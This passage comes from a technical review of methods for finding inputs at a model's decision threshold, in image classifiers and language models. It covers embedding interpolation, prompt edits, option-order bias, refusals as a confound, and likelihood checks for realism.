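A second setting, the guidance scale g, controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the embedding and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

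$$\hat u=u_{\text{without}}+g\,(u_{\text{with}}-u_{\text{without}})$$

The length of the embedding also matters here. Deckers and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion produces corrupted pictures or unwanted artefacts if the length is outside a certain range. If two embeddings have equal length and the angle between them is θ, their linear midpoint is cos(θ/2) times as long as each of them. This factor is 0.71 if they are perpendicular and 0.97 if the angle is 30°, so linear interpolation is safer between similar prompts.

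Longer prompts bring another problem, because the formula mixes embeddings position by position and unrelated words may share a position. *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending* (Huberman, Mokady and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prompts that describe a man with a ginger cat in his arms, one in the active voice and one in the passive. Mixing each of them with a similar prompt about a black cat gives different transitions. To address this, Huberman and colleagues have a language model rewrite the prompts being mixed so that they share a structure, then match the embeddings of corresponding words and interpolate between the matches. On 540 image edits, this reduced a measure of unevenness from 1.16 to 0.53.

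Pictures can change evenly from one class to another and still be meaningless. In one comparison of methods for blending two pictures, DiffMorpher had the smoothest transitions but produced "ghosting", in which the outlines of both originals overlap. A researcher should therefore look at the pictures near the threshold instead of relying on a smoothness score.

### From duck to rabbit

In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues ran the most direct test of an embedding path as a psychophysical series. They interpolated linearly between the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They made 300 pictures, one for each combination of five mixing levels from 0.3 to 0.7, six guidance scales from 2.5 to 15 and ten seeds. Each of 19 people saw every picture for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit".

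Hu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on the same pictures. The classifiers ranged from AlexNet, the oldest, to a vision transformer, and all were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To get a choice between duck and rabbit, they averaged a classifier's probabilities over two duck labels and over three rabbit labels, then divided the rabbit average by the sum of the two averages. They used the result as the probability of answering "rabbit" and drew a random answer for each picture. They did this 19 times to simulate 19 participants, and fitted a logistic curve with lapses to each set of answers, as they did for people.

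The table shows the average thresholds and the steepness of the curves at those thresholds, measured as the rise in the probability of "rabbit" per unit of α. Without lapses, β is four times the steepness, and a steepness of 8 means that the curve rises from 25% to 75% as α increases by about 0.07.

| Guidance scale | Threshold, people | Threshold, eight classifiers | Steepness, people | Steepness, seven classifiers | Steepness, AlexNet |
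|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.494 | 0.362–0.427 | 3.9 | 4.1–5.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.478 | 0.389–0.431 | 6.2 | 6.7–8.1 | 6.2 |
| 7.5 | 0.480 | 0.399–0.455 | 6.4 | 7.1–8.5 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.469 | 0.410–0.441 | 6.4 | 7.5–9.2 | 6.5 |
| 12.5 | 0.489 | 0.426–0.455 | 6.1 | 6.9–9.1 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 0.485 | 0.430–0.464 | 6.8 | 8.5–9.0 | 3.9 |

At every guidance scale, every classifier's threshold was further from the midpoint than the human average, in the direction that favours "rabbit". At α = 0.5 and a guidance scale of 7.5, the average fits imply that people choose "rabbit" about 62% of the time and the classifier ConvNeXt about 90%. These pictures are close enough to an even split for people, but getting an even split from ConvNeXt requires a lower α.

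Guidance changed both the threshold and the steepness of the curve. Between the lowest and the highest scale, all eight thresholds moved towards the midpoint, and AlexNet's moved most, from 0.362 to 0.464. Most of the increase in steepness for people came between scales of 2.5 and 5. A researcher should therefore fix the guidance scale before titrating. A low scale leaves more room for error in α, because the range that gives splits between 30% and 70% for ConvNeXt is about 0.09 wide at a scale of 2.5 and 0.05 at 15.

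The differences in steepness are less certain than those in threshold. The levels were 0.1 apart, a gap wider than the 25–75% range of most curves, and most of the printed confidence intervals for steepness lie entirely below their estimates. The simulated participants also judged the same ten pictures at each level and scale, so their scatter reflects the random draws and not the choice of seeds. This last problem matters less for the comparison with people, who judged the same pictures.

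A second experiment used elephants and rabbits, with 20 different participants, and found weaker differences. Classifier thresholds lay between 0.439 and 0.531, and average human thresholds between 0.481 and 0.526. At the lowest guidance scale, the human threshold was further from the midpoint than those of seven of the eight classifiers. The large shift towards "rabbit" is therefore partly specific to ducks and rabbits.

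Pictures made with the same α can differ in how strongly they favor one class. At α = 0.45, one seed may produce an obvious duck and another an obvious rabbit. The classifier's choices would then split evenly without any picture being ambiguous, and features would covary with the choice because they respond to ducks or rabbits. Comparing people's answers to each picture would reveal this. If people agree that the pictures a classifier calls "duck" are ducks, the pictures do not all carry the same evidence.

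### When a third class holds most of the probability

Dividing by the sum of the two averages ignores the probability the classifier assigns to its other 995 labels. Suppose it assigns one picture 96% on ImageNet's goose label, 2% on the duck labels combined and 2% on the rabbit labels combined. The averages are 1% for duck and 0.67% for rabbit, so the two-way probability of "rabbit" is 0.40. Another picture, with 50% on the duck labels and 50% on the rabbit labels, also gets 0.40, although only this second picture is a borderline input between duck and rabbit.

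The first picture would give misleading results in a feature analysis. The classifier assigns most of the probability to "goose", so the ratio between duck and rabbit depends on small differences between two very low probabilities. Features that covary with this ratio may not matter when duck and rabbit are the main candidates.

The example also shows that averaging favours the animal with fewer labels. Adding the probabilities instead would multiply the odds of "rabbit" by 1.5 for every picture and move the classifiers' thresholds slightly further from the midpoint. The elephant experiment uses two elephant labels but omits "tusker", another ImageNet label that fits elephants. If a classifier confidently labelled a picture "tusker", the picture would be scored only on the small probability left for the other labels.

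Hu and colleagues warn that their two-way value does not measure confidence over all 1,000 classes. They tested 120 pictures from the two ends of the duck–rabbit path. Seven classifiers identified all of them correctly by the two-way value and AlexNet missed one, so a general inability to tell generated ducks from generated rabbits does not explain the shifted thresholds. But this test does not measure how much probability the classifiers give to other classes in the middle of the path.

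A researcher can check this by recording the total probability of the two classes for every picture. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed people ambiguous digits and counted a picture as a success if the two intended digits received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. They called the result a bias if the less common digit received under 10%, and a failure if the two together received under 80%. The same limits could apply to a classifier's probabilities. If a vision-language model must answer with one of two letters, the researcher can make the same check by asking it a separate open question about what the picture shows.

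### Changes a person would not notice

A path can cross a model's boundary while the picture looks the same to a person. For a small change to a picture, the change in the logit difference is approximately

$$\Delta LD\approx\sum_i s_i\,\delta_i$$

where δᵢ is the change in pixel value *i* and sᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and the average sensitivity, ignoring its sign, is 0.01 logits per unit. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, shifts the logit difference by about 5.9 if every change pushes in the same direction. A person would see no difference.

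DeepDIG uses this sensitivity. Its first autoencoder changes the classifier's answer while keeping the copy as close to the original as possible, and the borderline pictures it makes from 1s still look like 1s. Wei and colleagues skip the path and steer a diffusion model towards pictures for which a classifier gives two digits equal probabilities, or on which two classifiers disagree. The diffusion model keeps the pictures close to real handwriting, and in nearly 80% of cases people mostly answered with one or both of the intended digits.

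However, the classifiers' uncertainty poorly predicted how much people disagreed about a given picture. For the VGG classifier, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of human answers was only 0.08. Training on human answers raised the correlation to 0.74. The initial correlation may have been low partly because of how the pictures were selected, since the method deliberately made many of them uncertain for a classifier.

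If imperceptible changes bring a model to its threshold, choice covariation can lead a researcher to the wrong features. Features that respond to fine pixel patterns may cancel out the evidence from a duck's bill, and small differences in those patterns may then decide the answer for each image. These features would covary with the model's choice, and changing them would change its answer. The researcher would be right about these images but could learn little about how the model recognises ordinary ducks.

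One test is to blur the borderline pictures slightly, or compress them, and run the model again. If the split moves from 50% to 95% while the pictures look unchanged, it depended on fine detail. Another test is to change the candidate features while the model processes ordinary photographs of ducks and rabbits. Changing a feature that the model uses to tell the two apart should also shift the logit difference for these photographs, even if the shift is too small to change the answer.

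## How can a prompt be moved gradually from one answer to another?

A researcher can move a prompt gradually from one answer to another by changing a number in it, changing how many statements support each answer, or making small edits to the wording. Tokens can't be mixed the way the pixels of two pictures can, because no token lies 37% of the way from "addition" to "subtraction". With access to the model's weights, however, a researcher can blend the lists of numbers that the model looks up for the tokens.

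### Changing a number

If a model has to choose between $50 today and a larger sum in a month, the larger sum can serve as the input level. The studies described earlier of choices between money now and money later work this way. The steps can be as small as a cent, so they are rarely too coarse.

A more serious difficulty is that consecutive numbers may not affect the model in similar ways. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, note that Llama 2 reads a two-digit number as two tokens and Llama 3 reads it as one. For Llama 3, changing 49 to 50 therefore replaces one token with another, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the two have similar effects. Models usually learn the order of numbers from their training text, but experimenters should use a coarse scan to check that the model's choices follow that order.

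The threshold also depends on the rest of the wording. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave models choices with stated financial outcomes. An early version of the prompts lacked spaces between some sentences and did not say that the chance of winning was 50%. A gamble that pays X dollars or loses $10 breaks even at X = 10 if the chance of winning is 50%, but if a model assumes the chance is 40%, the break-even point rises to X = 15. The study corrected the prompts and reported the data from the old wording separately. Thresholds measured with different wordings should also be reported separately.

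### Changing the amount of evidence

Many questions contain no number to adjust, but an experimenter can still vary how much evidence the prompt contains for each answer. The evidence can be a set of statements or a set of worked examples from which the model infers a task (in-context learning).

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example that would suit titration. The pairs "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit two rules, country to capital and country to largest city. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" fit only the second rule. If the prompt ends with "USA →", the first rule gives Washington and the second gives New York. A researcher could move the model between the two answers by replacing pairs such as "Australia → Sydney" with pairs such as "Australia → Canberra".

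*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes how behaviour changes as examples accumulate. The probability of the answer that the examples support follows an S-shaped curve, but each further example adds less than the one before. In terms of the logit difference, this means roughly

$$LD(N)\approx b+c\,N^{1-a}$$

where N is the number of examples, b is the model's preference without them, c is the strength of the evidence and a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast its effect diminishes. With b = −6, c = 2 and a = 0.5, the logit difference reaches zero at nine examples. The second example adds 0.83 logits and the tenth only 0.32, so the steps are finer if the threshold lies at a high count.

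The same study found that steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, shifts this curve left or right. Steering could therefore reach points between two counts. But it changes the activations the researcher wants to measure, so it is better to save it for testing features afterwards.

Strong evidence gives steps that are far too large. In an experiment by Tong and colleagues, examples showed addition, subtraction or multiplication with 17 possible answers, and each example had a 95% chance of being correct. For an ideal reasoner, one correct example on which the three operations give different answers multiplies the odds of the right operation against either competitor by 304, a step of 5.7 logits. That would take a model from choosing an option 5% of the time to 94%. A weaker source, such as a witness who is right 60% of the time about a question with two answers, gives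 a smaller step of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 logits.

Repeating a statement in a prompt may not add evidence. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts in which some instructions were copies and others were independent. The number of distinct instructions affected the answers, but the number of copies had no detectable effect. However, each distinct instruction shifted the log odds by only about 0.0003, whereas an ideal reasoner would have shifted them by about 2.6. Writing new statements instead of repeating old ones is a sensible precaution, but this result supports it only weakly.

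### A worked example with twelve statements

Suppose a prompt asks whether a courier delivered a parcel on Monday or Tuesday, and includes twelve short statements from neighbours, each naming one of those days. The researcher changes the level by replacing a Tuesday statement with a Monday one, which keeps the prompt's length about the same. Exemplars at the same level differ in the neighbours' names and the order of the statements. With five Monday and seven Tuesday statements, there are 792 ways to arrange the two days, even before the names are varied.

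In this invented example, each statement adds 0.6 logits to the answer it supports, and the model has a constant bias of 0.7 logits toward Monday. Replacing a statement that supports Tuesday with one that supports Monday therefore shifts the logit difference by 1.2 toward Monday. The table shows the share of exemplars on which the model answers "Monday", for two amounts of exemplar noise σ.

| Monday and Tuesday statements | Average logit difference | "Monday" if σ = 1.5 | "Monday" if σ = 0.5 |
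|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | −2.9 | 3% | 0% |
| 4 and 8 | −1.7 | 13% | 0% |
| 5 and 7 | −0.5 | 37% | 16% |
| 6 and 6 | +0.7 | 68% | 92% |
| 7 and 5 | +1.9 | 90% | 100% |

Two of the levels fall in the 30–70% range with the larger noise, but none does with the smaller. The range is about 1.05σ wide in logits, so a series is certain to contain a level in it only if its steps are no larger than that. The largest allowable step is therefore 1.57 logits for the larger noise and 0.52 for the smaller.

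If the steps are too coarse, the researcher can remove a single Tuesday statement from the five-and-seven version. This changes the logit difference by 0.6 instead of 1.2 and brings the share of "Monday" answers to 58% with the smaller noise, though it also makes the prompt slightly shorter. A vaguer statement, such as "I think it may have been Monday", could give an even smaller step. The researcher can also accept the 16% level, since the experiment then needs only about 45% more trials than at an even split.

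With access to the weights, a researcher may be able to include a fraction of a statement. Marro and colleagues gave each token a duration, which is normally 1. Transformers combine information from different positions in a step called attention, which takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. A token *s* with duration d_s gets the weight

$$\text{weight}_s=\frac{d_s\,e^{q\cdot k_s/\sqrt m}}{\sum_j d_j\,e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt m}}$$

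where q and k_s are vectors of length m that determine how relevant token *s* is to the current position. A token with duration 0.5 has half its usual weight before the division, and the tokens after it move closer to match. When Marro and colleagues shortened four sentences about things that Alice buys in a shop, Llama 3 answered as if she had bought fewer than four. On 200 how-to tutorials, shortening the steps made the models' counts pass through about three times as many values as they would have if duration had no effect.

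Half a statement might similarly count as half the evidence. Marro and colleagues tested counting, not how models weigh evidence, so a researcher would first have to measure how the logit difference responds to partial statements.

### Ordering edits by their effect

Small edits can also form a series. "Saw the courier" might become "thought she saw the courier", or "on Monday" might become "probably on Monday". The size of each effect is hard to guess, so the researcher has to measure it:

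1. Write a number of edits that each strengthen or weaken the evidence slightly.
2. Apply each edit to about 30 exemplars and average the change in the logit difference.
3. Combine the edits so that the expected logit differences form an evenly spaced series.
4. Run the combinations on new exemplars and use the measured shares of each choice.

Five edits with effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 logits, each either applied or not, give 32 combinations. If the effects are additive, these combinations cover a range of 3.1 logits in increments of 0.1. The effects may not be additive. For example, adding "probably" could make little difference to a sentence that already contains "thought". The fourth step would reveal this. It also corrects for luck, since an edit that seemed to have exactly the right effect on the first 30 exemplars may have a different effect on others.

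Researchers should separate edits that change the evidence from paraphrases that leave it unchanged. Paraphrases are examples of the same level of evidence, so they don't need to be ordered. If researchers order the edits by the model's own logits, the series will rise by construction, so the rise doesn't show that the model responds in an orderly way to the strength of the evidence.

### Blending token embeddings

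A language model begins by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that it learned in training. These numbers can take any value, so two prompts can be mixed in any proportion:

$$E(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,E_0+\alpha\,E_1$$

E₀ and E₁ are tables for the two prompts, each with one row per token. The researcher feeds E(α) to the model in place of ordinary tokens, which is possible with open weights but not through a typical commercial service.

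The two tables must have the same number of rows, or the formula is undefined. Matching words must also be in the same rows, as with the prompts for an image generator. If each word is one token, "the red car stopped there" and "the dark green car stopped" have equal length, but the formula mixes "red" with "dark" and "car" with "green". The safest pair of prompts differs in only one word, with the same number of tokens for that word in both prompts. All other rows then stay the same along the path.

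Whether two prompts have the same number of tokens depends on the model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Marro and colleagues prepared 200 questions about pairs of objects, such as whether apples or bananas can be eaten raw. Across six models, 59% of the pairs of prompts had the same number of tokens. The share was 84% for the two Gemma models and 34% for Llama 2 and Phi 3.

### Smooth changes between "yes" and "no"

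Marro and colleagues asked Llama 3 "Are ★ red?", where ★ was a blend of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". The model's answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the blend moved from apples to bananas. Its answer to whether a blend of cats and dogs meows also depended on where the blend lay between the two.

The smoothness test used the usable pairs from the 200 questions, with 40 steps per path. Each path's score was the steepest slope in the probability of an answer, divided by the total range of that probability. A straight line would score 1, and a jump within a single step would score about 40. The average score was 6.2, so the steepest step covered about 16% of the whole change. Model averages ranged from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3.

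This helps titration, because the change is spread over several steps and bisection can find a point where the two answers are nearly tied. If a curve with a score of 6.2 were logistic and ran from 0 to 1, it would rise from 25% to 75% over about 9% of the path. The average is only a rough guide, however, because Marro and colleagues chose four properties for each pair of objects, and two of these applied to both objects or to neither. Questions about those two properties should have the same answer at both ends of the path, so at most about half the paths lead from "yes" to "no".

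Smooth curves can also reverse direction. On 21% of the paths, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 5 percentage points outside the range set by the two ends. This can create an extra crossing, which is a reason to scan the path first. A third answer can appear between the ends. When asked for the most common colour of the apple–banana blend, several models answered "green" in the middle, although they answered "red" and "yellow" at the ends.

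### From addition to subtraction in Qwen3

Tong and colleagues blended instructions instead of objects in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The task was addition modulo 17, which is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 17. Each prompt contained an instruction, between 1 and 32 worked examples of addition, and a question to which addition, subtraction and multiplication gave different answers.

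One path led from "Perform addition modulo 17." to "Perform subtraction modulo 17." Both instructions are seven tokens long and differ in one word. A second path led from the same starting point to an artificial endpoint whose vectors had the same lengths as real ones. With 21 mixing levels, six example counts, eight prompts per count and two paths, the experiment had 2,016 points. At the two real instructions, the blended input gave exactly the same logits as the ordinary tokens, a check that takes little compute and is worth copying.

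Tong and colleagues measured how much the output changed per unit of distance between embeddings:

| Path and measure | First quarter | Middle half | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| To subtraction, log probability of the correct answer | 3.7 | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| To subtraction, log odds of subtraction against addition | 3.7 | 26.5 | 7.4 |
| To artificial endpoint, log probability of the correct answer | 1.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
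| To artificial endpoint, log odds of subtraction against addition | 1.2 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

On the path to subtraction, the output was 5.5 to 7.1 times as sensitive in the middle as near the starting instruction, depending on the measure. On the other path, it was 4.7 to 5.6 times as sensitive. For the measures in the table, the output was only two to four times as sensitive in the middle as at the far end.

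These results fit a model that follows one instruction for part of the path and then switches over a limited stretch. Titration needs smaller steps in that stretch than elsewhere. The log odds clearly do not rise in a straight line along the path, so a researcher who estimates the crossing by drawing a line between the two ends could miss it by a wide margin, while bisection would not be affected.

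The experiment does not establish that a usable threshold exists, though. Tong and colleagues report no point at which addition and subtraction were equally likely. The worked examples all showed addition, which may have kept the model choosing addition even at the subtraction end. The sensitivities also ignore the direction of each change, so a curve that rises and falls would score as highly as one that only rises. And because multiplication was a third candidate, addition and subtraction could be equally likely without each having a probability of one half.

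The design works well for studying choice covariation. The same blended instruction fits into many prompts with different examples and questions, so a researcher can set one α for a family of exemplars.

### Irregular boundaries in 2024

Results from an earlier study are less encouraging for paths made from ordinary tokens. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models up to 256 labelled examples, each a pair of numbers with one of two labels, and asked them to label every point on a 50-by-50 grid. In the simplest task, a straight line separated the two labels.

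None of the models separated the two labels cleanly. Patches of one label appeared inside the region of the other, both in Llama and Mistral models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and in GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. More examples improved accuracy but didn't remove the patches. Changing one of the two numbers step by step could therefore have switched the answer several times.

The boundary also moved when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the same 32 examples or renamed the labels, without changing the numbers. Storing Llama 2's weights with 4 bits each instead of 8 flipped answers where the model had been least certain, so a researcher should use the same precision for titration and measurement. Training on 1,000 other classification tasks made the boundaries smoother, but that doesn't help a researcher who wants to study an existing model unaltered.

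This is consistent with the embedding results. A network is a continuous function of its embeddings, so a small enough step along a blended path must produce a small change in the logits, whereas a step between written numbers may produce a large one. The patches also come from a single set of examples in a fixed order, so each map shows the boundary of one exemplar. Since the boundary moves when the examples are shuffled, the share of "A" answers over many shuffles may rise much more smoothly than in any one map, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

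The models in the study are two or more years old, and a repeat of the grid test on current ones is hard to find. Later work addresses related questions. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) compares in-context text classification with nearest neighbours and logistic regression on six data sets, but mainly by performance and agreement. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the logit in a simplified attention model. The formula separates the model's calibration from the noise from the particular examples in the prompt. This supports using fresh examples as a source of exemplar noise, at least in a simple model, but doesn't settle whether large models still have patchy boundaries.

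### The Decision Potential Surface

The methods so far assume that the two answers are known in advance. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define a boundary for free text, where the answer can be any sequence of tokens. For a prompt x, they compare the two most probable outputs, y₁ and y₂:

$$\Phi(x)=\big(\log P(y_1\mid x)-\log P(y_2\mid x)\big)^2$$

The value is zero exactly where the two outputs tie. Checking every possible output is infeasible, so the method samples K outputs and uses the two most probable among them.

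If each answer is a single token and both options lead all other tokens, Φ is the square of the logit difference. Squaring removes the sign, so bisection cannot use Φ to decide which half of a path to keep. For longer outputs, the estimate is too rough for titration. Liang and colleagues found that 10,000 samples kept the error in Φ below 64 with 90% confidence. At a true tie, an error of 64 would look like a very strong preference, a gap of 8 in log probability. The two leading outputs may also be "Yes." and "Yes, it is.", in which case a tie doesn't mean the model is undecided. The method is better suited to comparing whole regions of prompts before and after a model's safety training, which is how Liang and colleagues used it.

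### Option order and label bias

Models often favour the option that comes first, or a particular letter, whatever the options say. The standard remedy is to run every prompt in both orders. Let s be the preference for option A because of its content and b the preference for whichever option comes first. The logit differences in the two orders are then

$$LD_{\text{A first}}=s+b,\qquad LD_{\text{B first}}=s-b$$

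and the bias drops out of their sum. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) uses this to score which of two sentences a model prefers. It adds the log probabilities of the correct letter over the two orders and compares the total with that of the wrong letter.

The sum is a good score but a bad target for titration, for the same reason that a staircase should not mix the two letter assignments in the contrast task. If s is zero, b is 3 logits and the exemplar noise σ is 1, the model chooses A on 99.9% of prompts when A comes first and on 0.1% when B comes first. The model is almost never undecided, even though the average is exactly 50%.

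A smaller bias is easier to overlook. In the parcel example with σ = 1.5, suppose the model also favours the first option by 1.2 logits. With five Monday and seven Tuesday statements, it answers "Monday" 68% of the time when Monday comes first and 13% when Tuesday does. The average of about 40% looks acceptable, even though the split in the second order is poor. Titrating each order separately solves this, since four Monday statements with Monday first and six with Tuesday first both give 37%.

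If A is always the first letter listed, a preference for the letter A and a preference for the first position look the same. Listing B before A on some prompts separates the two. Word labels need swapping too, because Zhao and colleagues found that exchanging the names "Foo" and "Bar" could flip predictions. A yes-or-no question can be swapped for its opposite, such as "Did the parcel come on Tuesday?" for "Did the parcel come on Monday?"

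Some researchers correct for label bias after the model has answered. They run a neutral prompt, such as one with an empty text to classify, and adjust the label probabilities so that the labels are equally probable on that prompt. In titration, this correction moves the researcher's cut-off but leaves the model as biased as before. When a prompt's corrected logit difference is zero, the model still gives one answer a much higher probability.

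### Refusals and other answers

A model may refuse, say that it cannot tell, or write something unrelated, and the logits of the two options alone do not show this. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten minimal prompts, which did not state the task or the possible labels, with ten that did. The table gives the average accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B at classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

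| Prompts | Label with the higher logit | Label in the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 84.8% | 14.2% |
| With task and labels | 93.1% | 91.3% |

With minimal prompts, the logits usually favoured the right label, although the model rarely wrote it. Pecher and colleagues found that the label tokens often had extremely low probabilities under such prompts. Two labels can therefore be tied even when the model is likely to write something else, just as a classifier can give "duck" and "rabbit" equal probabilities for a picture it labels "goose". To avoid this, the prompt should name both options and ask for one of them.

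The researcher should also add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same option, such as "Yes" and "yes", and record the combined total for the two options. The 80% minimum suggested earlier for ambiguous pictures is reasonable for this total too. If only generated text is available, the researcher should count each reply as A, B or neither.

Leaving out the "neither" replies can create a false 50% split. Suppose a model leans towards A on 30 of 100 exemplars and towards B on 70, but refuses to answer 40 of those 70. The remaining answers split 30 to 30, even though the level is not at the threshold for the whole family. Because the B answers come only from exemplars that did not trigger a refusal, features related to refusing would covary with the choice between A and B.

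*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) records unanswered questions separately from scores and compares both between two versions of a prompt. A researcher can do the same at each level of a path. If refusals are rare and equally common at all levels, leaving them out does little harm. If they become more frequent towards one end, rewording the question is better, for example by asking which day the statements support instead of which neighbour is lying. If refusals persist, the researcher can treat "refuse" as one of the two options and find the level at which the model switches between refusing and answering.

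## Do threshold inputs still resemble the data the model was trained on?

Some threshold inputs resemble the training data and some don't, and an even split between two answers doesn't show which kind an input is. The model may be split because the input contains evidence for both answers or because it contains nothing resembling the training data. In the second case, the features that push the model towards one answer may play no part in its decisions on ordinary inputs.

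Three questions are easy to confuse here:

1. Is the input realistic, meaning that it could have come from the data distribution?
2. Is it naturally ambiguous, so that people would also hesitate between the two answers?
3. Does the model process it as it processes ordinary inputs?

An input can look realistic without being ambiguous to people, or the reverse. A duck photograph with imperceptible pixel changes looks realistic and people would easily recognize the duck, but the model is responding to patterns that ordinary photographs rarely contain. Two patches of noise with equal contrast are ambiguous to anyone, although few pictures in a model's training data look like them.

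### An even split from an unrecognised input

Suppose the logit difference is the evidence for A minus the evidence for B, plus a constant bias:

$$LD=E_A-E_B+b$$

If the model has no bias, a picture with 6 logits of evidence for "duck" and 6 for "rabbit" gives a logit difference of zero, and so does grey static with no evidence for either. If the model is biased, a staircase can settle on a picture with just enough meaningless texture to cancel the bias.

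Removing evidence separates the two cases. The logit difference should drop towards −6 if the researcher covers the bill in the first picture, but it should change little if they cover any part of the static. With a prompt, the researcher can delete the statements that support one answer. Whether the shift is large or small matters more than its exact value, since covering part of a picture also makes it less natural.

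The earlier check on the total probability of the two options is weaker, because a model that has to answer with one of two letters may give them nearly all the probability no matter what the picture shows.

### Likelihood under a generative model

Some generative models can calculate how probable a picture is, so an obvious check is to reject pictures with a low likelihood. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, showed that bad inputs can pass this check. They trained flow models that calculate a picture's exact probability density for each class. They then blended the pixels of pairs of real images from different classes and counted a blend as real if its likelihood exceeded a cut-off.

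The check worked on handwritten digits. Likelihood fell between the two real images, and every blend stayed above the cut-off on only 0.5% of 1,487 paths. The check failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. All the blends between 1,179 pairs passed, and on average they were slightly more likely than the real photographs at the ends. The same cut-off accepted only 78.6% of real test photographs. This comparison somewhat favours the blends, because Fetaya and colleagues used only endpoints that had already passed, but that selection does not explain why likelihood failed to fall in the middle.

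Fetaya and colleagues trace the failure to how little the class contributes to a photograph's likelihood. With ten classes, a model can assign the right one a probability of 99.999% if that class's log-likelihood is about 14 higher than each of the others. The log-likelihood of a whole image is in the thousands, and most of it depends on details such as the background and the animal's pose. To test this, they put CIFAR-10 photographs behind handwritten digits. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends no longer had a low likelihood.

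Lower contrast probably contributes too. Blending reduces contrast just as linear interpolation shortens latent codes, so the midpoint between two unrelated pictures of equal contrast has 71% of that contrast. Pictures with less contrast have less detail, which makes them easier for a generative model to predict.

Newer models have the same weakness. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images with the highest likelihood under diffusion models. They found blurry images and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by compressed file size. These images included seven strengths of blur, so the correlation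 among sharp photographs alone may be lower.

The most likely picture can be unrealistic because a high probability density doesn't mean that something occurs often. For the normally distributed latent codes of 100 numbers described earlier, the density is highest at the all-zero code, where the log density is about 50 higher than at a typical code. But random codes almost never come close to the all-zero code, because there are vastly more codes near the usual length of about 10.

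A researcher could therefore reject pictures with unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This would catch heavy blur, but most of the CIFAR-10 blends would still pass because their likelihoods were only slightly too high. A normal likelihood is therefore poor evidence that an input is realistic.

### What people see in boundary images

People can answer the first two questions directly if the researcher asks them separately. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) did this for part of the problem. It introduced Mimicry, a program that uses StyleGAN to search for images at a classifier's boundary. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network whose latent code has a separate part for each layer. The early parts mostly control shape, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour.

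Mimicry generates an image of the original class and takes the classifier's second most likely class as the target. It then generates an image of the target class and mixes the two codes layer by layer:

$$w'_l=\kappa_l\,w_{0,l}+(1-\kappa_l)\,w_{1,l}$$

where w₀ and w₁ are the codes of the original and target images, and κ_l is the weight for layer *l*. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights to reduce

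$$\frac{|p_0-p_1|}{p_0+p_1}$$

where p₀ and p₁ are the classifier's probabilities for the two classes. A second goal keeps the sets of weights different from each other. Each image could use up to 15,000 predictions, compared with about twelve for bisection along a single path.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with two earlier programs. DeepJanus describes a shape by its outline and moves points on it, so it works only on simple images. Sinvad adds noise to the latent codes of an autoencoder. About 20 people per data set looked at ten images from each program and selected every class they recognised, or none. The table shows how often they saw the original class (label preservation), the target class, and any class (validity).

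| Images | Program | Original class | Target class | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Mimicry | 46.0% | 42.2% | 96.5% |
| | Sinvad | 36.0% | 26.8% | 79.0% |
| | DeepJanus | 69.0% | 9.0% | 83.0% |
| Clothing | Mimicry | 41.7% | 28.0% | 94.4% |
| | Sinvad | 27.2% | 21.0% | 75.7% |
| | DeepJanus | 26.6% | 20.7% | 81.6% |
| House numbers | Mimicry | 24.0% | 32.5% | 86.5% |
| | Sinvad | 13.4% | 23.3% | 67.3% |
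| | DeepJanus | 32.8% | 7.8% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47.0% | 8.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sinvad | 25.5% | 12.0% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 18.8% | 6.4% | 71.1% |
| | Sinvad | 24.3% | 6.4% | 70.7% |

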